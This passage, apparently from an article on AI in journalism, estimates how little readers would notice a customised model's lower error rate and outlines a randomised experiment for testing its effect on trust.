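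A rough calculation suggests why a newsroom might see the same thing. Suppose a customised model cuts the share of a newspaper's stories that contain an error from 4% to 2%. Someone who reads 100 of its stories a month would encounter two fewer faulty ones. If readers notice one error in ten, that person would notice one fewer about every five months. If every story carried a label saying that the newspaper uses AI, the same reader would see that label 100 times a month.

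Readers might notice the difference if the original error rate were very high, or if the model prevented a mistake serious enough to become news. A newsroom could also make its accuracy more visible by publishing the results of the tests it runs before publication or by linking claims to their sources. Toff and Simon's result supports linking to sources, but a list of sources can reassure readers even if the story misreports them.

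To test properly whether customising a model affects readers' trust, a newspaper would have to assign readers at random to stories drafted by a customised model or a general one, with the same label and editing, for several months. It would also have to measure trust in the stories separately from trust in the newspaper, and check the error rates of both versions. Without the error rates, it couldn't tell whether readers had responded to accuracy or only to style.
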